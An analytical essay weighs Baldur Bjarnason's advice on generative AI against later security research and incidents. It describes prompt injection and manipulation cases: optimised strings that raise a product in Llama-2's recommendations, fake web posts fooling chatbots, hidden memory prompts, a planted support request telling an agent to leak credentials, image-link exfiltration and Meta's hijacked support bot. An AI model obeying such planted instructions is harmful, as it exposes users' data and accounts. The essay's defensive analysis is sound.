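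These results make it risky to rely on a low failure rate against familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly recognise attacks they have seen in training and can't reliably identify who is speaking. They attacked only OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5, and studied the internal activity of only four models, all mid-sized. According to a July 2026 report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, Ye and Cui had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ye said there was a "real probability" that the problem was fundamentally unsolvable.

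The best systems are no longer "wholly insecure" if the phrase means that an attacker will probably succeed, but they still are if it means that nobody can guarantee the attacker will fail. Schneier and Barath Raghavan support the second reading in an essay on Schneier on Security. They write that vendors can block particular prompt injection techniques but not the whole class of attacks, and that nobody knows whether a language model immune to them is possible.

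The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’* suggests that developers learn from engineers who work with unreliable materials, and build in safety margins. This makes sense for random failures, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point. How much resistance a system needs depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. A shop might accept an assistant that occasionally misdescribes a kettle, but not one that occasionally reveals customers' addresses.

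### Coffee machines

In *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* (2024), Bjarnason discussed how people can manipulate the pages a chatbot reads while answering. He started from a column by Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who disliked how chatbots described him. Roose consulted Profound, a company that analyses what chatbots say about brands, and Bjarnason saw its work as an attempt to automate old-style search engine optimisation. But he thought an experiment by two researchers Roose had also spoken to mattered more.

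Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the open model Llama-2 descriptions of ten invented coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. It almost never listed the ColdBrew Master, priced at $199. The researchers then added a short string of text to that machine's description, most of it nonsense to a human reader. To produce the string, a program started with a row of asterisks and replaced one token at a time, using the model's weights to find replacements that made the answer more likely to start with "1. ColdBrew Master". The machine reached the top of the list after 100 rounds of replacement, and with the finished string it came first in most of 200 test runs.

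These runs kept the products in the same order, which a real shopping assistant might not do. When the researchers shuffled them, the string improved the machine's rank in about 40% of runs and made no difference in about 60%. They also tried the QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second. On shuffled lists, the string lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Strings the program optimised on shuffled lists worked better for both machines.

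Bjarnason expected companies like Profound to find such strings fairly easily with their existing tools. This is doubtful, because by his own account Profound sends questions to chatbots and analyses the answers, whereas Kumar and Lakkaraju's method requires access to the model's weights. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that similar strings developed on open models had worked on GPT-4 in earlier research, but they didn't test their own strings on it. They also assumed that the assistant had already fetched the product's page and that no rival had doctored its description.

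Bjarnason predicted that this kind of manipulation would become "automated, weaponised, and industrialised", and that the usefulness of language models would plummet as AltaVista's had.

### The hot-dog championship

BBC journalist Thomas Germain needed no optimised string for his false hot-dog championship in February 2026. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Lily Ray, a search-optimisation expert, had told him such tricks were widespread. In another post he invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary repeated that too.

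This worked because chatbots sometimes search the live web before they answer, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains, although people often call the trick training-data poisoning. Germain had also chosen an obscure subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search figures for it were a flat line. His post was nearly all there was to find, so the chatbots had nothing to check it against.

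Later events fit this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival post naming herself champion, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that his claim now appeared in several places, including his BBC article, even though that article said it was false. By 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog had asked the chatbot Grok about the championship and learned that Germain had made it up. Publishing new pages for a chatbot to find was enough to change the answer, without retraining a model.

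The test also differs from prompt injection in the strict sense, because Germain's page contained no instructions for the chatbots. The chatbots treated his post as information, as their makers intend, and the information was false. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not have prevented this. A chatbot would have to assess which sources are trustworthy, a problem that search engines had long before language models.

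Businesses already use both methods. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. He also found a medical product whose maker had published a fake study about it. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies hide prompts telling an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so that one visit to a page can bias later answers. This is prompt injection that uses the assistant's memory, much as Greshake and colleagues had expected.

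Bjarnason was therefore right that an industry would form. Its methods are mostly cruder than the token strings that alarmed him, probably because a flattering list is easy to make and works well enough. But people haven't abandoned chatbots as they abandoned AltaVista. Germain says that Google now sends up to 70% fewer visitors to other sites for some kinds of search, because people read the AI summary and stop there. This gives manipulators more reason to target the summaries and makes readers less likely to notice the manipulation.

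Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI answers to its definition of search spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change clarified that the existing rules also cover AI answers in Google's search and added no new rules. The policy doesn't govern what ChatGPT or a shop's own assistant reads.

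Google began a round of spam enforcement in June. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* discusses it alongside research from Cornell Tech, which found that a single planted comment can change what an AI system recommends. Google can lower a spam site in its rankings, but it can't easily lower a popular forum over one dishonest comment.

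## His advice to businesses

A shop with a support assistant can't count on search engines or model vendors to stop every attack, so it has to decide what the assistant may do and who may use it. In his essay on prompts, published in Out of the Software Crisis, Bjarnason advises businesses not to connect a language model to external services or expose it to external users, and says they "absolutely should not do both".

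Connecting a model to other systems, such as customer accounts, lets an attacker reach those systems through the model. Public access lets a hostile user keep rewording a command until one version works. A public chatbot with no connections can embarrass a shop, but it can't issue a refund. If the shop connects that chatbot to its systems, anyone on the internet can try out commands on them.

### The market for lemons

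In the essay on ChatGPT, Bjarnason also advises businesses on what a closed model is worth. He complains in Out of the Software Crisis that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI won't document their training data, explain their fine-tuning or give impartial researchers enough access to replicate studies. He compares this to the used-car market in *The Market for 'Lemons'*, the economist George Akerlof's paper on what happens when sellers know more than buyers.

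Suppose a secure assistant is worth €1,000 a year to a shop and an insecure one €400, and half of those on sale are secure. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, €700. If a secure assistant costs its vendor €800 a year to provide, the vendor loses €100 on every sale and leaves the market. Shops then realise that only insecure assistants are left and offer €400, which still covers the costs of a vendor who spends €300 to provide one. A shop that would have paid €900 for a secure assistant can no longer buy one. Vendors of secure assistants would have stayed only if shops had believed that at least two-thirds of the assistants were secure.

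Bjarnason concludes that the only rational option is to price OpenAI's products as if they were "defective and manipulated", and to look for alternatives. The advice to pay less is reasonable, but Akerlof's model supports it only in part. Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, whereas a vendor may not know that somebody has poisoned its training data. The vendor does know how carefully it checked the data, and the buyer doesn't. Bjarnason also says the AI models all look "quite defective". If they are, and buyers know it, there are no good sellers for the bad ones to drive out of the market, as happens in Akerlof's model.

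Buyers can also test these products before signing a contract. A shop can run an assistant on a thousand old customer questions and pay someone to attack it. These tests would reveal ordinary mistakes and some weaknesses to prompt injection, but probably not a backdoor, because the poisoned models in Souly's experiments produced normal text until the trigger appeared.

Bjarnason has since become more doubtful about testing. In 2025, he argued in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* that people can hardly judge chatbots by trying them, because the tools trigger biases. He added that the results are volatile and the harms uneven, as with medicines. This is a good reason to distrust a manager's enthusiasm after a week with a chatbot. But medicines are tested in controlled trials, and a shop could run a small trial by comparing answers to the same questions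 with and without the assistant.

Vendors disclose more than they did in 2023. Some publish system cards, which report a model's test results and known faults. In May 2026 Anthropic also described how it restricts what its Claude products can reach on a user's computer and network, and disclosed some risks it had missed. Willison (2026) welcomed this because vendors rarely document such restrictions thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the restrictions. These documents help a business compare vendors, although the vendors write them and they don't let the business inspect the training data. A business that treated every closed model as equally defective would be ignoring this information.

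### Two editions of the book

The book gives broader advice than the essays, and much of it concerns errors and lawsuits more than attacks. Most of the chapters are behind a paywall, but the first edition's chapters have short public summaries that give the main reasons for the advice. Both editions' tables of contents are also public.

The first edition recommends specialised tools. According to Out of the Software Crisis' *Only use specialised Generative AI tools that you've vetted*, most generative AI invents facts, plagiarises and sometimes behaves oddly enough to ruin an organisation's reputation. It advises businesses to choose tools whose makers can give assurances about one field, and to confirm those assurances themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the lemons argument, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, though a tool with one job is easier to check than a general-purpose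 one. The advice also does little for security if the tool's maker rents the same general model as everyone else.

Bjarnason titles this advice "Avoid large and general-purpose generative models" in the second edition. The Economist instead suggests using a more powerful model than the task needs, because the most capable models are better at spotting malicious requests.

The first edition also has a chapter called "Prefer internal tools over externally-facing chatbots", which comes with a warning in Out of the Software Crisis about adding "novel and innovative security holes" to one's own products. The second edition turned this preference into a prohibition, "Do not give customers direct access to a generative model". Bjarnason had already taken that position in the essay on prompts, less than a month after the first edition came out. The word "direct" seems to leave room for an employee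 to check a model's draft before sending it to a customer.

He advises businesses that use a model to give it existing material to work on. According to *Use it primarily for derivation, conversion, and modification*, from Out of the Software Crisis, this leads to fewer errors and less legal and copyright risk than generating original output. The second edition puts "If you have to" in front of this advice. The advice offers little protection against prompt injection, since summarising a stranger's email is a kind of modification and gives the model any instructions the email contains.

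*Strengthen your defences against fraud and abuse*, from Out of the Software Crisis, points out that many of generative AI's faults don't affect spammers and scammers, and that only the high cost might stop them from using it. Bjarnason expects their tools to get past almost all existing safeguards against automated abuse, so he advises businesses to strengthen their defences. This advice applies even to a business that uses no AI.

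The first edition included a chapter from Out of the Software Crisis, *Prefer transparent and open generative AI*, which explained that training data is the biggest source of errors, bias and legal risk, and that a business can hardly assess data that a vendor keeps secret. The second edition has no such chapter, and Bjarnason has given no public reason for dropping it. In the 2025 essay on propaganda, he warned that even models run locally mostly come from corporations he considers politically compromised, but that essay appeared after the second edition. He had expressed a different doubt in 2023, when he called the available models "pseudo-open" and thought none of them ethical enough for a widely used commercial product.

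Bjarnason's recommendations therefore became stricter, although he maintains that his view of the technology did not. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, posted on 28 May 2026, he still considers language models useful only for a few specific purposes, and only when used with care. The only use he lists is speech transcription, and he excludes OpenAI's transcription model because it makes things up.

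Of the changes, the removal of the chapter on open models most suggests that his view changed, because it takes away one of the few ways he had offered to use the technology more safely.

### Limiting access

Official and practitioner guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly describes the problem as Bjarnason does but recommends different responses. *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, accepts that public bodies will build on language models. It tells them to monitor all of a model's inputs and check all of its outputs. Like Willison, it recommends repeating security tests whenever the model changes.

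The same guidance contradicts the first edition's preference for internal tools, or at least makes that preference less reassuring, since internal systems that communicate with a model "for almost any reason" are also open to attack.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), which began as an internal blog post for engineers at the company Liberis, gives an example. A company's staff use a model to read their task list, which automatically includes support requests from the public. An attacker submits a request with instructions for the model to look for login credentials and post them in a comment that the attacker can read.

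Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data through a model needs all three. Developers need to remove at least one, or divide the work so that no single step has all three.

*Agentic AI and Security* describes how a programmer might do this when a fault in a company's software requires research on public forums. In one session, the model reads the company's code and writes down what it needs to know. A second session searches the web without access to the code. A third uses the findings to fix the fault. The programmer reads each document before passing it on, so a person also has a chance to catch a planted instruction.

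This is more precise than Bjarnason's rule against connections, which would forbid all three sessions if "external services" includes the web and the company's code store. It is also easier to get wrong. Even a request for an image can carry data out, because the sender can put the data in the image's address. In May 2026 Willison described such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. A message could contain images from an attacker's server, and opening it could leak links to the user's files.

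For public chatbots, the trifecta leads to a position close to Bjarnason's. A public chatbot takes input from strangers and replies to them, so it always has both untrusted content and a way to send data out. Only the sensitive data can be removed, and ordinary access controls can do that. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant that can delete files or pay refunds may do damage without revealing anything, and Bjarnason's rule against connections covers that danger too.

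Many of these safeguards end with a person checking the work. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a report from MIT, finds that firms using generative AI increasingly ask professional and technical staff to supervise work they used to do themselves, much as pilots supervise an autopilot. Such supervision can fail badly, as when most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Cui, one of the role confusion researchers, advises organisations not to trust language models at all and to assume that anything an agent does could be unsafe. This may be the only option, though he calls it "not a great solution" in the report on Slashdot.

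### Meta's support chatbot

Meta did both things Bjarnason warns against. In March 2026 it announced an AI support system for its apps and said the system could prevent account takeovers, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. Anyone locked out of Instagram could chat with the assistant, which could start a password reset.

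Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers who got Meta's AI tool to link other people's accounts to new email addresses defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta told the authorities in Maine that the breach began on 17 April and that it discovered the breach on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. The true figure may be lower because the rightful owners may have opened some of the accounts Meta counted, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

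Bjarnason's rule would have prevented all of this, though perhaps not for the reason he gives. In its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta said that the assistant "functioned as intended". The company blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. If this is right, an ordinary web form with the same bug would also have let the attackers in, and one line of conventional checking might have kept them out. The attackers said the trick failed on accounts whose owners had switched on a second login step.

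Meta's explanation fits what the attackers did, which was simply to ask the chatbot, though Meta has an interest in blaming the bug rather than the product it had just advertised. The case is good evidence that companies carelessly connect chatbots to powerful functions, but as Willison noted, it hardly counts as prompt injection.

Meta disabled the chatbot and removed its ability to reset accounts, so for a time at least it was following Bjarnason's advice.

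### Waiting

Bjarnason's simplest recommendation is to wait two or three years. By then, he writes in *Fear Of Missing Out is lethal when somebody invents a footgun*, other companies will have suffered the consequences, and a business can adopt whatever has proved safe. He doesn't expect research to settle the matter sooner, because vendors pay for most of it and critical researchers have poor access to the models. The effects of a change in software development are also hard to trace, so they take time to show.

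In that 2023 essay, he proposes watching companies that have gone "all-in" on generative models, such as the programming-tools company Sourcegraph. He would consider a series of security incidents over several years significant, but not a single incident. He leaves out Microsoft because he thinks its security was always too poor to serve as a benchmark. In the first edition, he adds that being first is rarely an advantage in software, so businesses would lose little by waiting.

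Counted from the first edition, the three years ended in April 2026. In 2025, before they were up, Bjarnason instead advised people to hold off until the AI bubble pops. A crash would show that investors had paid too much for AI companies, but it wouldn't show whether a shop's assistant was safe, and a business could wait indefinitely for a crash to happen.

Businesses that wait also give up more than they used to, most clearly in programming. A summary from the first edition in Out of the Software Crisis says that language models could revolutionise programming but that the useful tools "don't exist yet". Useful tools now exist. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during most of 2025. In April 2026, after its engineers had begun using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search the code, it fixed 423. One Firefox release contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities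 found this way.

Software projects that avoid AI are still affected by it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, said he received four to five times as many security reports in May 2026 as in 2024. Many people now use AI to find security flaws, and the reports are better than they used to be. Attackers can search the same code with AI, so a project that refuses to use these tools may let them find its flaws first.

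Bjarnason complains that web developers have taken to language models "in a big way". Popularity doesn't make the models safe, as the Icelandic web shops he describes showed by trading for a decade with open databases. But it gives a business that is waiting for others to try the technology first plenty of experience to draw on, including Meta's.

His remaining objection is moral, and better security would not answer it. In the essay on waiting, he calls all existing generative products unethical because their makers used people's creative work without permission and now threaten those people's livelihoods. He offers his advice on reducing risk only to those who can't opt out, and asks everyone else to "just stop".

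For businesses that don't share his view, the drawbacks and benefits depend on the use. Mozilla's engineers ran a model on their own code and gave customers no access to it, which is consistent with his rule about external users. But the model was large, closed and general-purpose, a kind he advises businesses to avoid in the second edition of his book.
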